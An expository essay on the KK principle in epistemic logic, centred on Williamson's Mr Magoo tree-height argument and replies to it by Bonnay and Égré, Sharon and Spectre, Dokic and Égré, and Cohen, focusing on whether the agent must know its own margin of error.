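# Do arguments against the KK principle require an agent to know its own margin of error?

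## Knowing, knowing that one knows, and knowing how precisely one can tell

The KK principle is the claim in epistemology that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If Maria knows that the kettle is on, then she knows that she knows that the kettle is on. The name comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in which "Kp" is short for "the agent knows that p" and the principle is written "if Kp, then KKp". Since KKp is itself a claim to knowledge, the principle applies again and yields KKKp, and so on without end. The best-known argument against the principle, by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, concerns a man who judges the height of a tree by eye and knows something about how imprecise his eye is.

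The modern discussion starts with Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which has been the foundational text of epistemic logic ever since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Hintikka argued for KK in its fifth chapter, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his reasoning using a clarification he published in 1970. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once someone has it, no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing p. Suppose that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. Evidence that left open whether one knows p would not be conclusive, because further inquiry might reveal that one does not know p, and that would be a reason to stop believing it. So conclusive evidence for p also puts one in a position to know that one knows p. Hintikka granted that this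 is a very strong, idealised concept of knowledge, perhaps far from the everyday one. Most of the later debate is about knowledge as people ordinarily attribute it to each other.

Even some defenders of the KK principle think it is too strong when taken literally. Das and Salow say in *Transparency and the KK Principle* that knowing something plausibly involves believing it. On the literal version, everybody who knows that it is raining would then also believe that they know it, and on many accounts of belief people have no such second belief. Das and Salow therefore prefer a weaker form: whoever knows p is in a position to know that they know p. By "in a position to know" they mean able to form a belief that would amount to knowledge, whether or not one actually forms it.

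Even the weaker form has exceptions, though neither side treats them as important. A small child may know that the dog is outside but lack the concept of knowledge, and so be unable to think about knowing it. Someone may be able to dial a friend's number from muscle memory but not recite it, so that in a sense she knows the number but has no way of noticing that she does. Das and Salow set such cases aside, and the arguments below also leave them out. KK remains attractive without them because it seems odd for a speaker to announce that it is raining but decline to take a view on whether she knows that it is. If KK is false, it should be possible for someone to do this and be coherent.

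### Inexact knowledge, and two rules about knowledge

Much of what people know about sizes, distances and durations is inexact. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, gives the example of a pen that one might know is not 3 inches long without knowing whether it is 2 inches long or 2.1. This is knowledge because it rules out some lengths, but it doesn't settle which of the lengths close to the true one is correct. Besides sight, inexact knowledge can come from hearing how far away something is or remembering how long something lasted (Dutant and Rosenkranz 2019, *Inexact knowledge 2.0*).

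Two rules about knowledge come up in nearly every argument over KK. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever someone knows is true. A traveller may be sure from a printed timetable that her train leaves at nine, but if it leaves at ten, she only believed that it leaves at nine and did not know it.

The other rule is closure, on which someone who knows some things also knows whatever follows from them. For example, a man who knows that the bakery shuts at six and that it is now half past six knows that the bakery is shut. Without qualification, closure is false of actual people, who know the axioms of arithmetic but not every theorem. Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* describes several ways to handle this. One is to claim closure only for the few short inferences that a particular argument uses, which is usually enough.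 Another is to accept that the formal models describe a drastically idealised agent, who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, and ask whether KK holds for such an agent. If KK fails for that agent, the failure can't be due to poor logical ability. Williamson adds that being bad at logic doesn't help anyone satisfy KK.

### Three heights

Philosophers usually study KK with a model of the situations the agent might be in. A situation is accessible if everything the agent actually knows is true in it, or in other words if, for all she knows, she is in it. Because knowledge is factive, her actual situation is always accessible. The model then defines her as knowing p just in case p is true in every accessible situation. This second definition introduces an idealisation, because anything that follows from what she knows is also true in every accessible situation,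 so the model has closure built in and counts her as knowing it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see into. The yard may also contain a dog, which never barks. Two situations are accessible to her, one with a hen and a dog and one with a hen and no dog. Both contain a hen, so she knows that there is a hen. The same two situations would be accessible to her in either case, so in both she knows that there is a hen, and therefore she knows that she knows it.

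Zoe's situations fall into separate blocks, and she cannot tell the situations within a block apart. Inexact knowledge may have a different structure. Suppose a post is 1, 2 or 3 units tall and an onlooker judges its height by eye. She can tell 1 from 3, but not 1 from 2 or 2 from 3. If we draw a dot for each height and a line between any two heights she cannot tell apart, lines join 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but not 1 to 3.

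Suppose the post is 1 unit tall. The accessible situations are then those in which it is 1 or 2 units tall. The post is not 3 units tall in either of them, so the onlooker knows that it is not 3. To know that she knows this, she would have to know it in every accessible situation, including the one in which the post is 2 units tall. But 3 is accessible from 2, so in that situation she does not know that the post is not 3 units tall. She therefore knows that it is not 3 without knowing that she knows it, and KK fails in this drawing.

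One can repair the drawing in two ways. Rub out the line between 2 and 3, and the dots fall into blocks like Zoe's: the onlooker can tell 3 from everything else, and when the post is 1 unit tall she knows that it is not 3 and knows that she knows. Or add a line between 1 and 3. Then she never knows that the post is not 3 in the first place, and there is nothing for KK to be wrong about. Either repair makes accessibility transitive, which means that whenever it leads from a to b and from b to c it also leads directly from a to c. ("Shorter than" is a transitive relation. "Next door to" is not.)

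KK holds throughout a picture of this kind exactly when accessibility in it is transitive. This is a standard theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists with related results. To prove it, suppose first that accessibility is transitive and the agent knows p in situation a. Take any situation b accessible from a, and any c accessible from b. By transitivity c is accessible from a, so p is true in c. Since c was arbitrary, the agent knows p in b, and since b was arbitrary, she knows in a that she knows p. For the other direction, suppose that b is accessible from a, and c from b, but c is not accessible from a. Let p be the proposition that one of the situations accessible from a obtains. The agent knows p in a. But p is false in c, so she does not know p in b, and therefore in a she does not know that she knows it. In the drawing of the post, p was "it is not 3 units tall".

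None of this is an argument against KK, because drawing the three dots with only two lines already assumes that KK fails. A defender of KK will say that the drawing is wrong about knowers. The drawing is tempting because the relation "looks the same height as" does have this structure. In Williamson's example, people stand in a long line, some distance away, in order of height. No two neighbours look different in height, yet the first person is plainly taller than the last. If "looks the same height as" were transitive, the first and last would look the same height too. So somewhere in the line there are three people, A, B and C, such that A looks the same height as B, and B as C, but A does not look the same height as C.

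That fact concerns telling people apart, whereas accessibility concerns telling apart whole situations, which include the agent's own state of mind as well as whatever she is looking at. Williamson himself says that the step from one to the other is not trivial. The disputes over KK are largely about whether one can take that step, and what one must assume the agent knows in order to take it.

### What one can know about one's own margin

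A margin for error is how far a value must be from the true one before an agent can know that it is not the true one. Suppose a postal clerk weighs parcels in her hand, with a margin of 50 grams. She can know that a parcel does not weigh a given amount only if that amount is more than 50 grams off. Suppose also that she knows as much as her margin allows, and that weights are in whole grams. If a parcel weighs 500 grams, she knows that it weighs from 450 to 550 grams, but she cannot rule out any weight in that range.

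So far this is only a fact about her hands. She could have the margin without ever having thought about it, just as a toddler reaching for a cup has one.

Knowing that the margin is at least a certain size is a further step, though often an easy one. The clerk has checked enough of her guesses against the scales to know that she could never tell 500 grams from 505. She therefore knows that her margin is at least 5 grams, though it is in fact much larger. Dutant imagines a similar observer, whose error about a height is always substantially more than a tenth of an inch but who knows only that it is at least a tenth of an inch.

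It would take much more for her to know that the margin is exactly 50 grams, rather than 49 or 51. She would presumably need a long series of trials and a hand whose sensitivity did not change during the day. Williamson remarks that real observers typically do not know some such features of their own powers. Dutant and Rosenkranz think the same about someone looking at a clock face whose single hand has sixty possible positions. Normally, this person would not know whether she can judge the hand's position to within exactly ten steps.

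One might also know exactly where one's knowledge stops. For the clerk, this would mean knowing that 550 grams is the heaviest weight she cannot exclude. This differs from knowing the exact size of the margin, although people confuse the two. If she knew both that her knowledge stops at 550 grams and that it always stops exactly 50 grams above the true weight, she could subtract and, by closure, know that the parcel weighs 500 grams. She cannot know both, because her knowledge of the weight was supposed to be inexact. She might know her margin to the gram but be unsure where her knowledge stops, because she is unsure what the parcel weighs. Nothing said so far rules out the reverse, in which she has a complete list of the weights she has excluded but no idea how far the nearest of them are from the true weight.

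KK does not help an agent know where her knowledge stops, because the principle concerns knowing what she knows, and she must also know what she does *not* know. She can have some of this further knowledge without having all of it. Dutant and Rosenkranz argue that someone who sees the hand of a clock somewhere around position 20 can often know that she has excluded neither 20 nor 19. She can know this about several positions without knowing it about every position she has failed to exclude.

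The question is what an opponent of KK has to assume about the agent. Few people doubt that those who judge by eye or by hand have a margin for error. Williamson's man at the window has one, and Williamson also assumes that the man knows about it. Does the argument need that second assumption? If it does, can a defender of KK escape by denying that the man has this knowledge, and are there other arguments against KK in which the agent has a margin but need not know anything about it? One can also ask whether a language model that gives an estimate and then a range around it knows anything about its own error or merely has the error. The answers depend on whether an argument's premises include knowledge of a lower bound on the margin, of its exact size, or of the exact point where knowledge stops. It is easy to deny that anybody knows the exact size of their margin, but much harder to deny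 that the clerk knows she cannot tell 500 grams from 505. A reply to an argument that assumes knowledge of the exact size may therefore fail against one that assumes only knowledge of a lower bound.

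## The tree seen from a window: an argument that uses the agent's knowledge of its margin

In the fifth chapter of *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson describes Mr Magoo looking out of his window at a distant tree and wondering how tall it is. Williamson had already argued in a 1992 article, "Inexact Knowledge", that inexact knowledge and KK conflict. The tree is 666 inches tall, or about 55 feet. Magoo's eyesight is not nearly good enough to judge its height to the inch, and he has no other information about it. By looking, he comes to know, for example, that the tree is not 60 inches tall and that it is not 6,000 inches tall, but for all he knows, it is 665 or 667.

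Heights here are rounded to the nearest inch, and Williamson always picks out a height by its number. If he didn't, there would be a trivial sense in which Magoo knows that the tree is not 665 inches tall, because he knows that it is not one inch shorter than it is. But he doesn't know that this shorter height is 665 inches, so this doesn't help him.

When the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo can't tell by looking that it is not 665 inches tall, because his eyesight is not nearly good enough. The same goes for any other pair of neighbouring heights, so the margin principle is true of him: for each i, if the tree is i+1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. Williamson adds that Magoo has thought about his eyesight and his skill at judging heights, and knows that the margin principle is true of him. This is the known-margin premise. Égré (2006) restates the argument in *Reliability,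 Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* and introduces this premise as a "further assumption", which is easy to overlook.

### From 0 inches to 666 in 2,000 lines

The argument has five premises:

- The height: the tree is 666 inches tall.
- The starting point: Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows from things he knows.
- KK: whatever Magoo knows, he knows that he knows.
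- Known margin: for each i, Magoo knows that if the tree is i+1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall.

Williamson applies closure and KK only to the propositions in the argument. He stipulates that Magoo has thought about each of them, asked himself whether he knows it, and drawn the conclusions that follow. Magoo also has the concept of knowledge. The usual explanations for failures of KK, such as that the agent is a small child or has not considered the matter, therefore do not apply to him.

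The derivation begins like this.

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. (The starting point.)
2. Magoo knows that he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. (From line 1, by KK.)
3. Magoo knows that if the tree is 1 inch tall, he does not know that it is not 0 inches tall. (Known margin, with i = 0. **This line uses Magoo's knowledge of the margin principle.**)
4. Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. (From lines 2 and 3, by closure.)

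Line 4 comes from reasoning that Magoo can do himself. If the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it is not 0 inches tall. But he does know that it is not 0 inches tall. So the tree is not 1 inch tall.

Lines 5 to 7 repeat lines 2 to 4 for a height one inch greater, and each later round adds three more lines. After 666 rounds, line 1,999 is that Magoo knows the tree is not 666 inches tall. Since knowledge is factive, line 2,000 is that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, so at least one premise is false.

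Baltag and van Benthem give a shorter version of this argument in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*. They use KK and the premise that Magoo knows the margin principle to derive the rule that if he knows the tree is not m inches tall, then he knows it is not m+1 inches tall. Given the starting point, it follows that he knows of every height that the tree is not that tall. They write the margin principle and Magoo's knowledge of it as separate formulas, and their derivation relies on the second.

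### Why Williamson blames KK

Nobody wants to say that the tree has some other height, or that Magoo can't tell it is more than 0 inches tall. Williamson thinks the known-margin premise is also secure, so he has to reject either closure or KK.

One could worry about closure because each round of the derivation combines two things that Magoo knows, and each may carry a small risk of being wrong. After 666 rounds the risk could be large, even if it was negligible at the start. Williamson doesn't accept the view of knowledge behind this worry, since he thinks no probability short of 1 turns a true belief into knowledge. For example, someone whose ticket loses a huge lottery did not know beforehand that it would lose.

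He also gives a version that doesn't combine premises. Let M be the whole margin principle, for every i, and suppose that Magoo knows the single claim "M, and the tree is not 0 inches tall". By KK, he knows that he knows this. So he knows "M, and I know that the tree is not 0 inches tall", which implies that M is true and the tree is not 1 inch tall. He therefore knows "M, and the tree is not 1 inch tall", and he can repeat the reasoning. Each step takes him from a single claim to one of its consequences, which is always at least as probable as the claim itself. Magoo still knows his margin in this version, since M is part of what he knows at the start.

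The derivation also resembles the paradox of the heap. If you take one grain of sand from a heap, you still have a heap, and so, one grain at a time, a single grain is a heap. Most people think the paradox has something to do with the vagueness of "heap", and "know" is vague too. Williamson replies that we can make "know" as sharp as we like by choosing a very strict standard for it. Magoo knows fewer things on a stricter standard, and the margin principle only claims that there is something he does *not* know, so the principle becomes harder to falsify. Also, people accept the rule about grains because "heap" is vague, whereas the rule that takes Magoo from one inch to the next is, as Dutant points out, derived from the other premises.

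That leaves KK, and Williamson gives it up.

### Taking the knowledge away

If the margin principle is true of Magoo but he does not know it, line 3 becomes "If the tree is 1 inch tall, Magoo does not know that it is not 0 inches tall". Together with line 1, this implies that the tree is not 1 inch tall. But the premises don't imply that Magoo knows this, and KK applies only to what he knows, so the next round of the argument can't start.

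This shows that Williamson's own derivation of the contradiction is blocked. There might be another derivation, and to rule that out we need a case where the margin principle and all the other premises are true together.

Suppose instead that Magoo can always tell which 200-inch band a height falls in (0–199, 200–399 and so on) but can't tell apart any two heights in the same band. The tree is still 666 inches tall, so all he knows about its height is that it is from 600 to 799 inches.

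He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, since 0 is in another band. KK holds for him for the same reason it held for Zoe and the hen. He can't rule out any of the 200 heights in his band, but he would know the same thing at each of them, so he knows that he knows it.

The margin principle is true of Magoo as well. Williamson reads "if" in the weakest possible way, so an instance of the principle is false only when the tree is i+1 inches tall and Magoo knows that it is not i inches tall. The tree is 666 inches tall, so the instance about 11 and 12 can't be false, and only the instance about 665 and 666 could be. But 665 is in the same band as 666, so Magoo does not know that the tree is not 665 inches tall, and this instance is true too.

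He does not know every instance. For all he knows, the tree is 600 inches tall. If it were, he would know that it was in the 600–799 band, and so that it was not 599 inches tall. The instance "if the tree is 600 inches tall, he does not know that it is not 599" would then be false. Since he can't rule that situation out, he does not know this instance, although it is true.

For this Magoo, the derivation stops at line 1,800. He knows that the tree is not 599 inches tall (line 1,798), and he knows that he knows this (line 1,799). But line 1,800 would be that he knows the instance about 599 and 600, which is the only instance he doesn't know.

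So the premises are consistent if we assume only that the margin principle is true, and Williamson's argument against KK depends on Magoo knowing the principle.

The band example is enough to prove consistency, but it is not a realistic account of how anybody sees trees. Nobody's eyesight has sharp boundaries at 200, 400 and 600 inches. At 600 inches this Magoo has perfect discrimination in one direction, and the margin principle is true of him partly because the tree does not stand on a boundary. Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, would not call his knowledge inexact, because they use "precise" for any knowledge that divides the possibilities into separate blocks, however large. Dutant and Rosenkranz remark, about similar conditionals concerning a clock hand, that nearly all of them are true only because the hand is not at the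 position they mention, and that what matters is whether the observer knows them.

In a better example, the margin principle would be true at every height, but Magoo still wouldn't know it. The kind of model that the post and the hen illustrated can't provide such an example. In that kind of model, an agent knows whatever is true in all the accessible situations. If the principle is true at every height, it is true in all of those situations, so Magoo knows it and the contradiction comes back. A better example therefore requires a different kind of model, which Bonnay and Égré provide.

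### The instance at the edge

In the band example, the instance that Magoo fails to know is the one at the boundary between the heights he has excluded and those he hasn't. The same is true of any agent who satisfies KK and closure, knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and does not know that it is not 666 inches tall (because it is). Counting up from 0 by inches, there must be a first height for which the agent does not know that the tree is not that tall. Let n be the height just below it.

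The agent knows that the tree is not n inches tall, and by KK he knows that he knows it. If he also knew the instance "if the tree is n+1 inches tall, I do not know that it is not n", he could conclude by closure that the tree is not n+1 inches tall. But n+1 was the first height he could not exclude, so he does not know this instance.

The proof uses KK once and closure once. It applies to any agent with inexact knowledge of a height, whatever the size of the margin and however good the agent is at logic. If closure and KK hold, there is some instance of the margin principle that the agent does not know. (The instance might be false, or it might be true and unknown. The proof doesn't say which.)

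An opponent of KK can also use the proof to locate a failure of the principle. If Magoo knows every instance and closure holds, then he knows that the tree is not n inches tall but does not know that he knows it. He can't know this himself, though. To know "I know that the tree is not n inches tall, but I don't know that I know it", he would have to know the first half, which would make the second half false. Williamson suggests that this may be part of why KK is so tempting, since nobody can know of a particular failure of it in their own case.

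### How little Magoo has to know

Williamson's argument requires only that Magoo know a lower bound on his margin, as the postal clerk did with her 5 grams. The known-margin premise amounts to saying that Magoo knows his margin is at least an inch. His real margin is presumably many inches, and he could be quite unsure whether it is 10 or 40.

Dutant presents the case with a margin of exactly one inch, which is the same at all heights and which Magoo knows accurately, but observes that the argument doesn't depend on any of these simplifications. If Magoo knows only that his margin is at least a tenth of an inch, each round of the derivation goes up by a tenth of an inch, and it reaches the same contradiction in 6,660 rounds instead of 666. With a millionth of an inch it would take 666 million rounds. Williamson says that one could use a margin that small, although he doesn't think it necessary.

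But the bound that Magoo knows must not shrink towards zero as the heights increase. If he knew only that his margin at each height was greater than zero, the steps might get shorter and shorter, say 333 inches, then 166.5, then 83.25, and never reach 666. With one fixed step, however small, they would reach it. Williamson makes the related point that infinitely many margins can all be greater than zero even though there is no fixed positive amount that they all exceed.

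So a defender of KK who rejects the known-margin premise has to say that there is no step, not even a millionth of an inch, that Magoo knows is always too small for him to see.

Williamson also extends the argument to higher levels. He argues in the same way as before that someone can know that they know something without knowing that they know that they know it, but now Magoo has to know that he knows the margin principle. For the level after that, he has to know that he knows that he knows it. Williamson thinks that for any finite number of levels one can adjust the story so that Magoo has this knowledge.

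But say that Magoo endlessly knows something if he knows it, knows that he knows it, and so on forever. KK cannot fail for endless knowledge, because anyone who endlessly knows something also, by definition, endlessly knows that they know it. So if we replace "knows" with "endlessly knows", the other premises contradict each other without KK. Williamson concludes that Magoo can't endlessly know the margin principle, endlessly know that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and also have endless knowledge that is closed.

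This seems to me to help the other side a little, if one may put it from the defender's point of view.

Williamson's proof shows that Magoo can't endlessly know both that the tree is not 0 inches tall and every instance of the margin principle. Anyone who accepts KK without restrictions thinks that all knowledge is endless, so when they say that Magoo can't know both, they are applying Williamson's result to ordinary knowledge.

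### Why he should know it, and what it costs to say he doesn't

Williamson's reason for the premise is that Magoo can work it out. Anyone who could tell from a window that a 666-inch tree is not 665 inches tall would have far better eyesight than Magoo. The same reasoning applies to other heights, and Magoo knows his own eyesight well enough to realise this. This is an ordinary kind of self-knowledge, the kind that leads people to use a tape measure. Williamson thinks people can have it in nearly every area. For example, they can judge roughly how much sugar is in their tea or how many steps they took on their last walk, and they can know that they couldn't get it right to the grain or to the step.

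By line 4, however, Magoo is relying on reasoning as well as his eyes. Williamson holds that reasoning does not fully make up for the limits of Magoo's eyesight, and that Magoo knows this. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, reply that Magoo's knowledge of his limits covers only what he learns by looking.

Suppose that someone keeps KK and closure but denies the premise outright, and that Magoo's margin is 20 inches. Magoo can exclude every height up to 645 inches, but not 646. On this view, he does not know the conditional "if the tree is 646 inches tall, I do not know that it is not 645". So for all he knows, the tree is 646 inches tall and he knows that it is not 645. He therefore has to allow that he may have just distinguished the tree from one an inch shorter by looking from his window. This is a strange possibility for him to leave open, because he has poor eyes and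 has thought about how poor they are.

A defender of KK can make Magoo's ignorance of the instance at the edge look less strange. That instance is equivalent to "either the tree is not 646 inches tall, or I do not know that it is not 645". If KK holds, Magoo knows that the second half is false, so he can know the whole disjunction only by knowing that the tree is not 646 inches tall, which nobody thought he knew. On this view, his ignorance of the instance is just his ignorance of the tree's height. The opponent will answer that Magoo knew the instance before he went to the window, from long experience of misjudging trees, and that one look at a tree shouldn't take this knowledge away. That answer is good but not decisive, because Magoo does gain relevant information by looking, since he learns which heights he has excluded.

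Giving up KK also creates problems, and Dutant lists several. If Williamson is right, no possible agent, however idealised, could satisfy KK for any piece of inexact knowledge. Each further "knows that" also requires the tree's actual height to be another margin away from the height being ruled out. With a margin of 20 inches, a 666-inch tree and Williamson's model, Magoo can put "I know that" 33 times in front of "the tree is not 0 inches tall" and still be right, but not 34 times, because 34 times 20 is more than 666. It is hard to believe that the 33rd and the 34th really differ. Dutant finds it surprising that there is any limit to how many times Magoo can truly add "I know that" to "the tree is not a thousandth of an inch tall".

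### A Magoo who satisfies KK and has a margin at every height

Bonnay and Égré want to keep KK while allowing for realistic eyesight, which can't tell a size from others very close to it. They imagine someone who judges by eye whether objects will fit in a box. Objects of 11 centimetres or less fit, and the observer can't tell apart sizes that differ by 1 centimetre. Looking at a 10-centimetre object, he can't exclude 9 or 11, but all three would fit, so he knows that the object fits. Under the usual rule, he knows that he knows this only if he would also know it at every size he can't exclude. If the object were 11 centimetres, he couldn't exclude 12, which doesn't fit, so he wouldn't know that the object fits. Therefore at 10 he does not know that he knows it.

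Bonnay and Égré object that 12 centimetres should be irrelevant, since the observer is looking at a 10-centimetre object and can tell 10 from 12 perfectly well. They therefore change the rule for determining what an agent knows about his own knowledge. One still looks at the situations he can't exclude, but in each of them one asks what he knows in his *actual* situation, not what he would know if he were there. Under this rule the observer knows that the object fits, knows that he knows it, and so on. Closure still holds, and so does KK. The observer also knows what he does not know, so he always knows exactly which sizes he has and hasn't excluded.

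Magoo has a 20-inch margin, so whatever the tree's height, he can't exclude any height within 20 inches of it, and the margin principle is true at every height. When the tree is 666 inches tall, he knows that it is not 645 inches tall, and he knows that he knows it, but he can't exclude 646. One instance of the margin principle is that if the tree is 646 inches tall, he does not know that it is not 645. Under the new rule, we evaluate this instance at 646 using what he actually knows at 666, which includes that the tree is not 645. So he does not know the instance, even though it is true at every height. Bonnay and Égré note in a technical remark that, under their rule, a statement can be true throughout one of their models without the agent knowing it.

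As Dutant reads them, Bonnay and Égré accept the margin principle and reject the known-margin premise. He thinks the consequences are implausible, because their Magoo couldn't know even a much weaker principle. Suppose that Magoo's margin is an inch and that he assumes only that it is at least a tenth of an inch. This assumption is true and very cautious, but the same calculation shows that he can't know it. Wherever his knowledge stops, there is a height that he has excluded and another, a tenth of an inch taller, that he hasn't, and he fails to know the instance of the weaker principle about those two heights.

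This is a serious objection, and it applies to anyone who keeps KK and closure, not only to Bonnay and Égré. The proof about the edge works for steps of any size, so they all have to say that there is no step, however tiny, for which Magoo knows every instance. Robert Stalnaker, who also defends KK, argues in a dialogue that Magoo does not know them. Whether this is as bad as Dutant suggests depends on whether Magoo can express his modest knowledge of his eyesight in another way. For example, "My margin is at least a tenth of an inch" might be a claim about how far the true height can be from his best guess, and a defender of KK could accept that he knows this.

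## Quiz dates and eyesight: does the agent know a margin for all its knowledge, or only for what it sees?

Perhaps Magoo does know how poor his eyes are, and Williamson has described this knowledge too broadly. Cohen (2023) argues for this in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* with a story about a quiz.

Aya and Bob teach a class together, and Dim, Tim and Kim are students in it. On Sunday night Aya emails the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. A few minutes later Bob emails them that he hasn't managed to contact Aya, but that if they know from what she told them that there is no quiz on a certain day, then there is no quiz on the next day either. He adds that there will be a quiz sometime that week.

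Dim thinks the teachers have contradicted each other. He knows that the quiz isn't on Monday, so by Bob's rule it isn't on Tuesday. Now he knows that it isn't on Tuesday, so it isn't on Wednesday, and he can go on like this until no day is left. Tim objects that Dim assumes the students know that they know there is no quiz on Monday. Tim thinks they don't, and that they can say only that there is no quiz on Monday. Kim thinks the quiz can't be on Monday or Tuesday, but could be on any later day.

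The teachers give the quiz on Wednesday morning, and Kim was right. Bob's rule covers only days that the students can rule out from what Aya told them. They can rule out Monday that way, so the rule lets them rule out Tuesday. But they need both Aya's information and Bob's rule to rule out Tuesday, so the rule doesn't cover Tuesday and they can't use it to rule out Wednesday. If Bob had written "if you know, no matter how, that there is no quiz on a certain day", Dim would have been right.

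Cohen's Magoo looks at a clock face without marks when the time is 12:17. He can see that the minute hand is not at 00. A friend, also named Bob, is an expert on what people can perceive. This Bob doesn't know what Magoo saw, but he knows that Magoo's eyesight had a margin of error of one minute during that look. He tells Magoo that if Magoo knows by eye that the hand is not at a certain minute, then it is not at the next minute either.

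| The quiz | The clock |
|---|---|
| Aya's email: no quiz on Monday | Magoo's look: the hand is not at 00 |
| Bob's rule about what the students know from Aya | Bob's rule about what Magoo knows by eye |
| Aya and Bob together rule out Tuesday | Eyesight and Bob together rule out 01 |
| Dim uses the rule again for every later day | Magoo uses the rule again for every later minute, as in Williamson's derivation |
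| Tim denies that the students know that they know | Williamson denies KK |
| Kim uses the rule once | Cohen lets Magoo use the rule once |

In Williamson's story, Magoo learns his margin by reflecting on his eyesight rather than being told it. Cohen thinks this makes no difference, because in both versions the knowledge of the margin comes from something other than his look at the hand. It also doesn't matter that Magoo ends up knowing more than he could see. If God told him that the hand is not at 16, he would know this even if the hand were at 17 and his eyesight were no better.

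Kim doesn't reject KK. She needs to know that she knows about Monday, and that she knows it from Aya, before she can use Bob's rule.

### "Just by looking"

Sharon and Spectre had raised the same objection fifteen years earlier, without the example of the teachers. They first suppose that the margin principle is true of Magoo whatever his source of information. Say he has measured a tree that is 101 inches tall. If he knows that it is 101 inches tall, then by closure he also knows that it isn't 100. But the tree is 101 inches tall, so the margin principle implies that he doesn't know that it isn't 100. Therefore he doesn't know that it is 101. The same reasoning works for every other height, and he can't know that the tree has a height it doesn't have, because knowledge is factive. Magoo could therefore never know the height of a tree, even with a tape measure.

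Williamson could accept this argument, since his Magoo has no tape measure and doesn't know the tree's height. But it does establish that the margin principle is true of Magoo only because of where his knowledge comes from. Sharon and Spectre add that Magoo has to know where it comes from. Suppose a reliable friend, Ms Magee, tells him that the tree isn't 50 inches tall, and he has no idea how she found out. He now knows that it isn't 50 inches tall, but he can't conclude that it isn't 51, because for all he knows she measured it.

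They therefore restate the premise. In the new version, Magoo knows that if the tree is i+1 inches tall, he does not know *just by looking* that it is not i inches tall. The derivation then goes as follows.

1. Magoo knows just by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
2. He knows that he knows this just by looking. (From line 1, by KK.)
3. He knows that if he knows just by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall, then it is not 4 inches tall. (The restated premise.)
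4. He knows, by looking and inferring, that the tree is not 4 inches tall. (From lines 2 and 3, by closure.)
5. He knows that he knows this. (From line 4, by KK.)
6. He knows that if he knows, by looking and inferring, that the tree is not 4 inches tall, then it is not 5 inches tall. **(Blocked. The restated premise covers only what he knows just by looking.)**

KK occurs twice here without causing a contradiction. Line 2 assumes a little more than KK, however, because Magoo also has to know *how* he knows. Someone can lack this further knowledge, as in Cohen's example of a person who knows that Paris is the capital of France, and knows that he knows it, but has forgotten where he learned it. Sharon and Spectre point out that a defender of KK could reject the derivation for this reason alone. They don't pursue the point, because Magoo could surely know in some cases that he is relying on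 his eyes. They also say that they aren't defending KK, only rejecting this argument against it.

Magoo can also see that a 666-inch tree is not 4 inches tall, or 5. Sharon and Spectre think Williamson's version is so persuasive because for many steps Magoo only derives things he could have known anyway, and by the time he derives something new we have stopped checking the steps. They suggest starting at the closest height to the true one that he can exclude by eye, say 500 inches. It seems reasonable for him to infer that the tree isn't 501 inches tall either, but much less clear that he can go on to 502. If each step is 10 inches, they stop finding the inference intuitive after one or two steps.

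That intuition doesn't settle much, because on Williamson's view Magoo doesn't know that he knows about the height at the edge, so he can't even get to 501. The two sides disagree about whether line 2 or line 6 is faulty.

### Seeing, and knowing what one sees

Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, criticize Williamson for conflating perceptual and non-perceptual knowledge. Égré explains that someone who sees that it is raining may well know that she knows it, but she doesn't *see* that she knows it. In the known-margin premise, Magoo's knowledge about his eyesight is reflective, while the knowledge it is about is perceptual.

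Égré gives perceptual and reflective knowledge different rules. Perceptual knowledge is only about the world, not about what one knows. Reflective knowledge satisfies KK and closure, and whoever knows something perceptually also knows reflectively that she does. Under these rules, if Magoo sees that the tree is not i inches tall, he knows reflectively that it is not i+1 inches tall. He can't repeat the step, because it requires perceptual knowledge, and reflective knowledge doesn't give him that. Égré compares this with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, Magoo might know that the tree is not a certain height without being able to see that it isn't.

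Josh Snyder objected to Égré that knowledge about one's own eyesight can seem perceptual. A patient who can't tell whether a small letter on an eye chart is an O or a D seems to discover the limits of her eyesight by looking. Égré replies that her visual experience leads her to judge that she can't tell, but that she doesn't see this in the way she sees letters. This seems right, but it only helps if reflective knowledge has no margin of error, or at least not the same one as perceptual knowledge. As evidence for this, Égré says that when he judges by eye that a chair is less than two metres tall, he also knows that he believes he knows this, and can add more layers without any sense that his knowledge is fading. That sounds true to the experience, but someone whose knowledge was in fact running out might have the same impression.

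Dutant objects that this solution makes "know" ambiguous and that its margins never add up, so that knowing that one knows something requires no more distance from error than knowing it. Although he also objected to the extra margin that Williamson's view requires for each further "I know that", he thinks people can have partial information about their own states. Magoo might estimate the tree at 100 inches and be slightly wrong about what his estimate was. Dutant objects to models of this type because they can't allow for such errors.

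The charge of ambiguity doesn't apply to every version of the reply. "Know by looking" needn't use a special sense of "know", just as "arrive by train" doesn't use a special sense of "arrive". Cohen also prefers a single notion of knowledge, and argues against having two. The students know about Monday from one email and about Bob's rule from another, so the same puzzle arises without any perceptual knowledge. Distinguishing several kinds of knowledge also produces many versions of KK, each of the form "if one knows something in way A, one knows in way B that one knows it in way C". There are 8 versions for two kinds of knowledge and 27 for three. A defender of KK who accepts some of these and rejects others will seem to be choosing whatever blocks Williamson's argument.

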